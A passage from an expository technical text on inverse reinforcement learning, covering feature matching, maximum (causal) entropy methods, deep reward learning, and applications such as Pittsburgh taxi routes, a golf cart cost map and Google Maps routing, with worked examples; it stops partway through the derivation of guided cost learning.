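The argument so far assumes that the designer's list of features covers everything the expert cares about. Abbeel and Ng show that the method degrades gradually when it doesn't. Suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) plus a remainder of size at most e. Over a whole trajectory, the remainder changes the return by at most e/(1 − γ), so two policies with identical feature expectations can differ in return by up to 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a remainder of 0.01 per step, that is 2 out of a possible 100.

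This is reassuring only when the remainder is small. In the earlier example, where the learner is given only the average number of tolls, the two-toll route might also run past a building site that the commuter can't stand. The learner can match the average by taking that route one morning in four, far more often than the commuter does, or by never taking it and splitting its mornings between the other two. Both options match the average exactly, and feature matching has no rule for choosing between them. Maximum-entropy methods provide one.

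One remedy is to add features. Abbeel and Ng note that every reward is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature. However, the 128 by 128 grid with four actions has 65,536 such pairs, so at the same accuracy as before, their bound rises to about 190 million demonstrations. With more features, the learner must also reproduce more of the expert's habits, including those unrelated to the task.

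The learner may be unable to match some features. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star but the learner can't. Collecting stars then perfectly distinguishes the human from the learner, so the learned reward may put its weight on stars. The learner may then chase stars it can't get and finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human by other means. Abbeel and Ng avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can optimise any linear reward. Christiano suggests that the human look at what the classifier has learned and stop collecting stars.

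### Learning the features

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) returned to feature matching with neural networks, twenty years after Abbeel and Ng. Its learner builds its own features and does not have to solve a full planning problem for each new reward.

Successor features are feature expectations that start from a particular state and action. For a policy π, ψ^π(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of features if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. For any linear reward with weights w, the Q-function is w·ψ^π(s, a), so a learner with ψ^π can evaluate its current policy under new weights without further learning. A neural network learns to estimate ψ^π by adjusting its prediction for a state and action towards the features of that state plus γ times its own prediction for the next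 state and action.

Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The learner acts in the environment and stores what happens.
2. It subtracts its own feature expectations from the expert's and uses the difference as the weights w.
3. It changes its policy slightly in the direction that increases w·ψ^π.
4. It updates the features and the network that predicts ψ^π.

Step 2 uses the projection algorithm's rule, but it subtracts the current policy's feature expectations from the expert's, where Abbeel and Ng subtracted those of a mixture of all earlier policies. Among weight vectors of the same length, the one that points along this difference gives the expert its largest advantage over the learner. Subtraction is enough to find it, whereas adversarial methods train a second network to find such a reward. For the subtraction, the learner estimates its own feature expectations from the starting state using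 stored transitions, including those from older policies. The estimate sums the differences between ψ^π in one state and γ times its value in the next, which cancel to leave the starting value, as potentials do in reward shaping.

The version that worked best trains the features φ so that the next state can be predicted from φ(s) and the action. If the features depend only on states, a recording of the expert's states is enough, without the actions.

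Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a collection of simulated robots that includes a two-legged walker and a quadruped. Each learner received one demonstration and a million steps of practice, and the results are averages over ten runs. The method's overall score was 16% higher than the competing methods' score. Behavioural cloning, which was also given the expert's actions, almost completely failed with so little data. On the two-legged walking task, its average return was 35, compared with 917 for successor feature matching.

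Successor feature matching leads the adversarial methods less consistently, with the highest average return on six of the ten tasks. On the cheetah's running task it scored 649, compared with 782 for a moment-matching method, and on the walker's running task it scored 654, compared with 706 for OPOLO, another method that learns from states alone. Jain and colleagues also had to write or adapt the code for two of the adversarial methods themselves. Their evidence on stability is more convincing. When they switched to a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, the moment-matching method's return on the quadruped's running task fell from 434 to 107, while their own method's return rose from 672 to 706.

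The choice of features still matters a great deal. With a random, untrained network as φ, the walker's return for walking fell from 917 to 244. With features that predict the action between two successive states, it rose slightly to 936, but the quadruped's return for running fell from 672 to 118. Jain and colleagues expect that features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour can also express the expert's reward. The results on these ten tasks support this, but they have no proof. The method also does not solve the problem of exploration, because the learner still has to come across the states that the expert reaches.

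The method also doesn't produce a final reward function. As in the commuter's example, the weights point towards the remaining difference between the expert's feature expectations and the current policy's, and they shrink towards zero as that difference does.

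## Maximum entropy: choosing among the behaviours that match

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations gets the same return as the expert, but it may behave nothing like the expert. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip driving in circles on the interstate for 136 miles.

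The commuter's average of 0.5 tolls per trip also doesn't determine a single set of route probabilities. It fits any probabilities of the form (0.5 + t, 0.5 − 2t, t) for the routes with zero, one and two tolls, where t is between 0 and 0.25. The commuter's own frequencies correspond to t = 0.1, while a learner with t = 0.25 never takes the one-toll route.

### The exponential form

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the principle of maximum entropy, from a 1957 paper by Jaynes, and chooses the matching distribution with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero if one trajectory is certain and highest if all trajectories are equally likely. Any matching distribution with lower entropy would favour some trajectories for reasons that are not in the data.

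Let φ(τ) be the total of the features along a trajectory τ, and μ_E the average of these totals over the expert's demonstrations. The learner looks for the probabilities p(τ) that maximise the entropy

H(p) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ)

while satisfying Σ p(τ)φ(τ) = μ_E and Σ p(τ) = 1. Attach multipliers w to the feature constraint and a multiplier λ to the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1:

−Σ p(τ) log p(τ) + w·(Σ p(τ)φ(τ) − μ_E) + λ(Σ p(τ) − 1).

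At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero, so −log p(τ) − 1 + w·φ(τ) + λ = 0. Solving for p(τ), and choosing λ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

p(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(τ′)).

The sum Z(w), called the partition function, runs over all trajectories. The multipliers w, introduced to enforce the constraints, act as the weights of a linear reward. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. The derivation treats every trajectory as something the agent can choose, which is correct only if actions have deterministic outcomes.

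In the commuter example, the only feature is the number of tolls, with weight w. If x = e^w, the three routes have probabilities proportional to 1, x and x², and matching the commuter's average of 0.5 tolls requires 3x² + x − 1 = 0. The solution is x = 0.434, so w = −0.83 and the probabilities are 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. These differ slightly from the commuter's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 because the model matches only the average. The commuter's distribution has an entropy of 0.898, just below the maximum of 0.901 for that average. Adding a second feature that marks the two-toll route would make the fit exact, with a weight of −0.69 per toll and a further −0.41 for that route.

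With the learned weight, the model can also predict what the commuter does when the city puts a toll on the free route. The toll counts on the three routes become 1, 1 and 2, and the predicted probabilities of taking them are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18.

Maximum entropy can also be justified without appealing to preferences missing from the data. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a game in which an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that match. The learner's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens, and the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case average loss. In the commuter example, this distribution has an average loss of log Z(w) − 0.5w = 0.901 against every commuter who pays 0.5 tolls on average. A learner that predicted t = 0.25 would have a lower average loss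 against a commuter who behaved that way, but it would give the one-toll route zero probability, so its loss would be infinite if the commuter ever took that route.

### Fitting the weights

The same weights also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. Under the exponential model, the average log-likelihood of the expert's trajectories is

ℓ(w) = w·μ_E − log Z(w).

The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ p(τ)φ(τ), the feature totals that the model expects, so

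∇ℓ(w) = μ_E − Σ p(τ)φ(τ).

The gradient of ℓ is the expert's feature counts minus the model's, so it is zero exactly when the two match. Since ℓ is concave, gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global.

Starting from w = 0, the model gives each of the commuter's three routes equal probability, for an average of one toll per trip. The gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. With a step size of 1, the weight moves to −0.50, −0.68 and −0.76, and eventually converges to −0.83. The difference only updates the weights here, whereas Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm used a similar difference as the weights themselves, so they fluctuated and shrank as the match improved.

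This removes some of the ambiguity in the reward. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because it predicts equal use of the three routes. Doubling the weight changes the predicted probabilities to 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03, so the data now determine the scale of the reward. Potential-based shaping still can't be detected from the data, because it adds the same constant to every return and dividing by the partition function cancels that constant.

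Small samples can make the weights diverge. If the commuter happened to take the free route on every recorded morning, the likelihood would keep rising as the weight went to minus infinity. Ziebart and colleagues cite Dudík and Schapire's result that allowing a bounded error in each feature expectation amounts to penalising the absolute size of the weights, which keeps them finite.

### Summing over every route

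A road network has far too many routes to list, but the learner can compute the partition function without listing them. Ziebart and colleagues do this with a backward pass from the destination and a forward pass from the start. With certain outcomes and rewards attached to actions, the algorithm is:

1. Set Z = 1 at the destination.
2. Going backwards, give each action the weight Z(s, a) = e^{r(s, a)} Z(s′), where s′ is the state it leads to, and give each state the sum over its actions, Z(s) = Σₐ Z(s, a). Repeat for a large fixed number of steps.
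3. Divide to get the policy, π(a | s) = Z(s, a)/Z(s).
4. Going forwards, put all the probability on the starting state and let the policy spread it: D_{t+1}(s′) = Σ D_t(s) π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a), summed over s and a.
5. Add up D_t(s) over time to get the expected visits to each state, multiply by the features and compare the totals with the expert's.

A small network has three routes from A to B. One is a direct road. The other two share a road to a junction, then take separate roads to B. Each route has a total reward of −2, which the routes through the junction split into −1 before it and −1 after it. The backward pass gives the junction a weight of 2e⁻¹ = 0.74. At A, the road to the junction gets a weight of e⁻¹ × 0.74 = 0.27 and the direct road gets e⁻² = 0.14. The driver therefore heads for the junction with probability 2/3, and each route has probability 1/3, as it should when their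 rewards are equal.

The result is a single stochastic policy, whereas Abbeel and Ng needed a mixture of several. However, the partition function can be infinite, even if every reward is negative. Suppose each step has a reward of −0.5 and every junction offers two roads onwards. Each extra step doubles the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each by only 0.61, so the total weight of routes of a given length grows by 21% per step. Ziebart and colleagues note that the partition function cannot be infinite at the maximum-entropy reward weights if the demonstrations all end after finitely many steps.

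### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Drivers rarely agree on the best route. Ziebart and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. Their main test used GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible transitions at intersections. They described each route with 22 features, such as miles at each speed and the number of hard left turns. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

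Each model received the start and destination of a test trip and had to predict the route.

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Choice action by action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Choice action by action, cheapest route under the learned costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
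| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

On the 90% measure, maximum entropy beats maximum margin planning by 6.4 percentage points, but it beats the route with the lowest action-by-action cost by only 2.2. Ziebart and colleagues report that maximum entropy's lead is statistically significant on every measure. The bigger difference is in the log-probabilities, which matter if the model is used to estimate how likely a driver is to take a particular street. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave a typical trip nearly three times the probability that the action-by-action model did. Maximum margin planning does not produce probabilities.

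A model with probabilities can also guess where a driver is going. By Bayes' theorem, after a driver has travelled from A to B,

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) · Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination),

where each Z sums over all routes between the two places. The ratio is high if the driver has made good progress towards that destination. In one of the paper's examples, a driver heading west had taken such an inefficient route to three eastern destinations that the model split almost all the probability between the other two.

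Routes also depend on circumstances. In 2009, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, reported that a version of the model with information on the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion matched 61.0% of routes at the 90% level, compared with 44.0% for the fastest route.

The original algorithm did much worse in a later test. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) used 19,359 taxi trips from Porto, Portugal, on a network of 292,604 road segments. They found that the 2008 algorithm computes the model's feature counts only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them. Their own exact algorithm predicted routes better than choosing the shortest one, but the 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights both did far worse than the shortest route. The published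 algorithm can therefore fail badly on a problem similar to the Pittsburgh one. This does not invalidate the Pittsburgh result, since Ziebart and colleagues had fitted their model to a limited set of reasonably good routes, which may have protected it from the worst errors.

### Choosing one action at a time

In the action-by-action model in the table, the driver picks each turn with probability proportional to e^{Q*(s, a)}, where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir used this rule in 2007, as did Neu and Szepesvári.

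On the small network above, the best continuation is worth −2 whichever road the driver takes from A. The rule therefore gives the direct road a probability of 50%, and the two routes through the junction share the other 50%. Equally good routes get different probabilities because Q* records only the value of the best continuation, not the number of good ones. Routes with few branches get too much probability and routes with many branches too little, a problem known as label bias. The same routes can have different probabilities on the way back from B, where all three roads may branch at the same point.

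The action-by-action rule can even make a worse route the most likely one. If the direct road is worth −2.5 instead of −2, the rule still gives it a probability of 0.38, against 0.31 for each of the other routes. Maximum entropy gives it 0.23 and the others 0.38 each. A learner that fits the action-by-action rule to real drivers can therefore mistake the shape of the road network for a preference. The rule's likelihood function may also have several local maxima.

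Counting every route equally gives extra weight to directions that branch, which is right only when the branches are real alternatives. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) objects that under the classical model the odds between two routes depend only on their rewards, not on the structure of the network. If the two roads from the junction merely pass on either side of the same small square, few drivers would think of them as separate options. The maximum-entropy model still sends two thirds of the traffic that way, and the 50–50 split of the action-by-action rule looks more sensible.

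### The gamble

In the taxi study, a driver who turned left always ended up on the left-hand road. When outcomes are random, the agent no longer chooses the whole trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues handled this case in 2008 by multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions:

p(τ) ∝ exp(w·φ(τ)) · Π T(s′ | s, a).

They presented the formula as an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

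Consider an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal chance. Both are worth 0 on average. There are three trajectories:

- The safe action has weight e⁰ = 1.
- Gambling and winning has weight ½e = 1.36.
- Gambling and losing has weight ½e⁻¹ = 0.18.

The gamble's total weight is 1.54 out of 2.54, so the formula gives it a probability of 0.61. The exponential raises the winning trajectory's weight by more than it lowers the losing one's. The winning trajectory has 88% of the gamble's weight, although the coin is fair. With stakes of +3 and −3, the probability of gambling rises to 0.91.

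This affects inference as well as prediction. An expert who is indifferent between the two actions will gamble half the time. The formula reproduces that behaviour only if gambling earns an extra reward of −0.43, so the learner would wrongly conclude that the expert dislikes gambling.

Gleave and Toyer give a more alarming case. A safe path reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The 2008 formula accounts for the probability of the lucky outcome only by subtracting log 2, or 0.69, from that trajectory's reward, as though the agent could choose to be lucky. No real policy can make a trajectory more likely than the chance outcomes it requires. The safe path always has the higher expected return, but if the discount factor is small enough, the formula makes the shortcut's lucky trajectory more probable than the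 safe path.

Snoswell and colleagues show that the formula exactly solves a different problem. It gives the distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's features while staying as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the distribution that the dynamics alone would produce. The matching distribution can change the coin's odds. The forward pass of the 2008 algorithm uses the real odds, so its feature counts belong to a different distribution from the one the learner is supposed to fit. Snoswell and colleagues' algorithm computes the counts from the distribution being fitted.

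The correction made a large difference on FrozenLake, a slippery grid of 16 cells. With 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm's average error was 55, against 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for a revised version from 2010. The error is the total loss of value, over all states, from planning with the learned reward instead of the true one. The expert reached the goal in only about 82% of episodes, and the error never fell to zero until the researchers removed the failures from the demonstrations. This fits the gamble example, since a model that treats luck as choice has less to account for when it is fitted only to lucky episodes.

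### Maximum causal entropy

The remedy is to count only the randomness in the agent's own choices. In 2010, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the maximum-entropy principle to settings where information arrives step by step. For a Markov decision process, the causal entropy of a policy is

H(π) = E[−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

The entropy of whole trajectories equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, which Osa and colleagues call "bonus entropy". An agent that maximised the total would gain log 2 from the coin toss itself, so it would gamble with probability 2/3 even if the coin were kept fair.

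Causal entropy is called "causal" because it conditions each action only on what the agent knows when it acts, which is the state it is in. Conditioning on all the states, including later ones, would give an entropy of zero in the gamble however randomly the agent behaved, because the outcome reveals the choice.

The learner now looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature expectations. With multipliers w for the feature constraint, the quantity to maximise is

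H(π) + w·(μ(π) − μ_E).

For fixed w, the term w·μ_E is constant and w·μ(π) is the expected return under the reward r = w·φ. The inner problem is therefore reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness. Working backwards from the last step gives its solution, the soft-optimal policy.

On the last step, the agent in state s maximises Σₐ π(a | s)[r(s, a) − log π(a | s)]. This is the same calculation as for the trajectories above, so the solution is π(a | s) = e^{r(s, a)} / Σ e^{r(s, a′)}, and substituting it back gives a value of log Σₐ e^{r(s, a)}. One step earlier the problem has the same form, except that each action's reward now includes the discounted value of the state it leads to. Carrying on in this way gives the soft Bellman equations:

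Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The ordinary Bellman equations set V(s) to the largest Q-value. The logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated Q-values is a soft version of that maximum and is always slightly larger. If two actions each have a Q-value of 0, the soft value is log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is the bonus for choosing between them at random.

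In the gamble, both actions have an expected reward of 0, so the soft-optimal policy picks each with probability 0.50, whatever the stakes. Without discounting, the 2008 formula in effect replaces the average Σ T V(s′) with log Σ T exp V(s′), which is larger whenever the possible outcomes differ in value. Here the difference is 0.43, the size of the false dislike that the learner inferred above. If every action has only one possible outcome, the two expressions are equal, so the taxi-driver example is unaffected. Ziebart and colleagues had already published a version of the new recursion in 2009, apparently with a logarithm missing.

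Learning follows the same pattern as before. The learner solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, follows the resulting policy forwards to compute its feature expectations, and moves the weights by a small multiple of μ_E − μ(π). Gleave and Toyer show that this step also increases the likelihood of the demonstrations, which for a fixed starting state s₀ is, on a log scale and up to a constant,

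(the expert's average discounted reward) − V(s₀).

With deterministic transitions and no discounting, V(s₀) is the logarithm of the partition function, so this reduces to the earlier formula for ℓ(w). With random transitions, the result assumes that the transitions in the demonstrations follow the true dynamics on average, which is only roughly true of a small dataset. The likelihood version can also be used with rewards that are nonlinear in the features. Gleave and Toyer note that such rewards lose the maximum-entropy justification but seem to work well in practice.

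Soft value iteration, which solves the equations by repeated substitution, converges to a unique solution when γ is below 1, because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extend the method to large populations of interacting agents that seek to maximise their long-run average reward. This setting has no discount factor to guarantee convergence, so they modify the transition probabilities to restore the guarantee. They learned policies that closely matched the expert's in two numerical examples, on malware spread and consumer choice, but assumed that the learner knows the expert's long-run statistics exactly.

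*Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) points out that maximum causal entropy restricts in advance which joint distributions it considers, and argues that the original justification for this restriction is incomplete. The paper's own method gives the same distribution in the example it discusses, so the two methods differ there only in their justification.

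### What counts as a mistake

The soft-optimal policy also models human error. It describes an expert who usually picks the best action but sometimes slips at random. An action whose soft Q-value is 1 lower than another's is 2.7 times less likely, and one that is 5 lower is about 150 times less likely, so mistakes that lose little reward are common and those that lose a lot are rare. Each slip is independent of the last, given the state. The advantage, as Gleave and Toyer explain, is that every set of demonstrations has some probability under the model, even if no interesting reward makes all of them optimal. Maximum margin planning does poorly on such data because it looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores clearly higher than all other behaviour.

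People also repeat the same mistake. For example, a commuter who has never discovered the free route might take the one-toll route every morning. The average is then one toll per trip, which the model with a single toll feature matches at w = 0. That weight implies that the commuter doesn't mind tolls, and the model predicts the free route one morning in three. More mornings of data would not help, because the model of the commuter is wrong. Adding a feature for each route would fix the prediction, but the fitted reward would represent the commuter's ignorance of the free route as a dislike of it.

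Some apparent errors are responses to something the features leave out. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students who drove regularly to choose between routes in six situations, including rush hour and just after snow. For the journey they knew best, only 6 of the 21 chose the same route every time. The other students' changes of route would count as noise in a model without the weather or the time of day. The version with traffic and time information made better predictions, which suggests that some of the taxi drivers' apparent mistakes were also responses to conditions the features had left out.

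Timing is another difficulty. In a simple Markov model, the chance of stopping an activity is the same at every step, so short durations are always the most likely. Ziebart and colleagues object that this does not describe someone who brushes their teeth for about 90 seconds. In a preliminary test on time-use diaries from 12,248 Americans, their model needed 118.3 bits to encode a day's activities, while an ordinary Markov model needed 122.6. The improvement was only slight, even though their model also used age, gender and time of day.

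## Replacing linear rewards with neural networks

A linear reward gives each feature a fixed weight, regardless of the values of the other features. Some commuters avoid tolls except when they are late for work, and a linear reward can capture this only if the designer includes a feature for "toll while late". A neural network can learn such combinations itself, and it can start from raw measurements such as laser scans, for which nobody has a good list of features.

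Researchers had already tried other non-linear rewards. From 2007, Ratliff and colleagues used boosting, which adds simple functions one at a time. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun used Gaussian processes, which estimate a state's reward from stored examples with similar features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner argue in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that a Gaussian process becomes slow when the reward is complicated, because it needs many stored examples. The time a trained network takes to compute a reward does not depend on the number of demonstrations.

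### The new gradient

Let r_θ(s) be the reward that a network with weights θ gives to state s. Write n_E(s) for the expert's average number of visits to s, and n_θ(s) for the number that the maximum-entropy model expects under the current reward. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

∇ℓ(θ) = Σ_s (n_E(s) − n_θ(s)) ∇r_θ(s).

The first factor is the derivative of the likelihood with respect to the reward of a single state. It is positive for states that the expert visits more often than the model predicts. The second factor is the network's gradient, ∇r_θ(s), which backpropagation computes. If the reward is linear, this gradient is the feature vector φ(s), and the formula reduces to the earlier difference in feature expectations.

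Suppose a network starts by giving the commuter's three routes equal rewards. The model then predicts that the commuter takes each route one morning in three, while the observed frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting the predicted frequencies from the observed ones gives error signals of 0.27, −0.03 and −0.23, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to raise the first route's reward and lower the others.

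With a linear reward, the likelihood was concave, so every local maximum was a global one. Even a tiny network can lose this concavity. An example is a network whose reward per toll is the product uv of two weights. The best value for the commuter was −0.83, which the network can produce with u = 1 and v = −0.83, or with u = −1 and v = 0.83. Halfway between these two solutions, both weights are zero and the expected number of tolls per trip is 1 instead of 0.5, so the likelihood is lower. A concave function can't be lower halfway between two of its maxima, so the likelihood is not concave in u and v. Gradient ascent that starts at u = v = 0 also never moves, because the derivative for each weight is a multiple of the other weight, and both are zero.

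A form of feature matching still holds if the network's last layer is linear. The derivatives of the reward with respect to that layer's weights are the outputs of the layer before. When the gradient of the training objective is zero, the expected values of those outputs are therefore the same for the learner and the expert, provided training does not also penalise large weights. But these features are learned, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the expert's true reward only if that reward is linear in them.

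### Planning at every step

Wulfmeier and colleagues' deep maximum-entropy learning keeps the rest of Ziebart's method. At each update, the learner runs the network on every state to get a reward map, computes the expected visits n_θ(s) with Ziebart's backward and forward passes, and backpropagates the difference between these and the expert's visits through the network.

The two passes together solve a complete planning problem, and training may need thousands of updates. The method therefore requires known dynamics and a state space small enough to sweep repeatedly.

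The 2015 experiments used small grids and demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. On a 32 by 32 grid scattered with coloured objects, a cell had a positive reward if it was close to objects of two particular colours and a negative reward if it was close only to objects of the first colour. The linear model could not represent this rule well. The Gaussian process learned it from few demonstrations, and the network needed more to do as well.

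In a second test, which Wulfmeier and colleagues designed themselves, every cell was red or blue. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can express this rule. If we average a linear reward over all patterns with the same number of blue cells, the average changes by the same amount with each additional blue cell, whereas the true reward goes from zero to positive to negative to zero. The network learned the rule, while the Gaussian process needed many more demonstrations because it had to estimate the rewards of 512 patterns almost one by one.

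Both tests supplied features that suited the true reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues also replaced these features with the raw contents of each cell and used a five-layer convolutional network to find the spatial patterns. The network approached the same performance but needed more demonstrations.

### Cost maps for a golf cart

Self-driving vehicles often plan with a cost map, which is a reward map with the sign reversed. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) learned one in *Watch This* for a modified golf cart that shares pavements and cycle paths with pedestrians in Milton Keynes. Over a year, 13 people drove the cart for more than 120 km. The researchers cut the recordings into over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each and held back 5% for testing.

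The network's input is a 25-metre-wide square of ground divided into 25-centimetre cells. For each cell, two laser scanners supply the average height, the variation in height and whether the cell was visible. The network outputs a cost for every cell. With 10,000 cells and a few possible moves from each, the planning problem is small enough to solve at every update.

The baseline was the hand-made cost map the team already used on its vehicles. It treats large variations in height as obstacles and enlarges them by the radius of the cart.

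| Test on recorded drives | Learned map | Hand-made map |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the driver's path | 0.200 | 0.284 |
| Drivable paths wrongly rejected | 20.6% | 44.1% |
| The same distance, miscalibrated scanner | 0.267 | 0.432 |
| Drivable paths wrongly rejected, miscalibrated scanner | 52.5% | 97.1% |

The rejection rates are for maps that reject every path known to end in a collision. An error of one degree in a scanner's pitch can make flat ground look like an obstacle, which is why the hand-made map became nearly useless. The network had learned from data with the same fault, including drives across that ground, so its advantage comes partly from having adapted to a fault that nobody had corrected for in the hand-made map.

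The figures come from the best of three architectures, which combined fine detail with a coarser view. A version with only the coarser view predicted the drivers' paths better on average than the hand-made map did, but it was unusable for planning because it rejected every drivable path at the threshold needed to exclude all collisions.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also found that the learned costs were blurred around obstacles. People drive along the middle of a path, so the demonstrations contain little information about its edges. They suggested adding examples of collisions. *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner, 2016) trained the network to reproduce a hand-made cost map and then refined the network with demonstrations.

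### Routes in Google Maps

The 2008 taxi study covered one city, but *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the same family of methods to a worldwide road network with 200 million states. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that a good route has to balance travel time against tolls, directness, road surface and local preferences. The demonstrations were 110 million trips people made using Google Maps navigation, with another 10 million for validation.

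Learning a reward has a practical advantage here over learning a policy, because the reward of a road stays the same whatever the destination, while a driving policy needs a different rule for each one. Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast search for the best route.

Planning at every update still took the most computation. To reduce it, the researchers gave each region its own model and merged road segments where the driver can only go from one to the next. They also replaced the full maximum-entropy policy with a hybrid. For the first H steps, the modelled driver chooses probabilistically, taking many routes into account. After that, the driver follows the best route, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. With H = 0 this is a form of maximum margin planning, with H = 1 it is the action-by-action rule from the previous section,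 and with no limit on H it is maximum entropy. A horizon of 10 steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy.

The researchers compared several kinds of reward in nine cities, starting each from Google's hand-tuned reward. A route counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's exactly. The learned rewards in the table use the hybrid method, and the parameter counts are for the whole world.

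| Reward | Parameters | Correct, driving | Correct, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | – | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| A separate weight for every link | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus link weights | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

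The last of these raised the share of correct driving routes worldwide from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For two-wheelers the relative gain was about 24%, but this was measured only in the nine cities because Google lacked worldwide data for them. Training the global model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines.

The neural network accounts for only a small part of this accuracy. For driving, replacing the linear reward with a network adds 0.7 percentage points, while replacing it with separate link weights adds 3.7. The network has a larger effect on the predicted probabilities. With link weights alone, the average negative log-likelihood of the drivers' choices is 26.7, far worse than the linear model's 3.9, and adding the network lowers it to 2.9.

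Some of the link weights correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This weight improves directions, but it doesn't show that drivers prefer gates, and it can't help with new roads. The reward that gave one number to each of the commuter's named routes was similar. The shared models also did worse outside the region where they were trained.

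The model of how drivers choose made less difference than the reward. With a reward that combined the network and link weights, the hybrid found 50.3% of driving routes, maximum entropy 50.1% and the action-by-action rule 49.9%. The hybrid's lead over maximum entropy has a p-value of 0.051, so it could be due to chance. Maximum margin planning was clearly behind, at 46.8%.

Maximum entropy also had the problem of an infinite partition function described earlier, and *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives the exact condition for it. The condition uses a matrix containing the exponentiated reward of each move between roads, leaving out the destination. The partition function is finite if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. In the earlier example with two roads at each junction, the eigenvalue is 2e^(−0.5) ≈ 1.21,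 which corresponds to the 21% growth per step. During training, rewards too close to zero made the loss jump, and the researchers controlled this by choosing starting values and learning rates carefully.

### When there is no map to sweep

A robot arm's joint angles and torques are continuous, so an algorithm cannot go through its states one by one, and its engineers may not know how the objects it handles will move. The learner can still try actions and record what happens. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) uses such trials to estimate the partition function.

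Let r_θ(τ) be the total reward of a trajectory τ, and let q(τ) be the probability density with which some sampling policy produces it. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

Z = ∫ exp(r_θ(τ)) dτ = ∫ q(τ) · [exp(r_θ(τ)) / q(τ)] dτ.

The second integral is an average over trajectories drawn from q, so M samples give the estimate

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(r_θ(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

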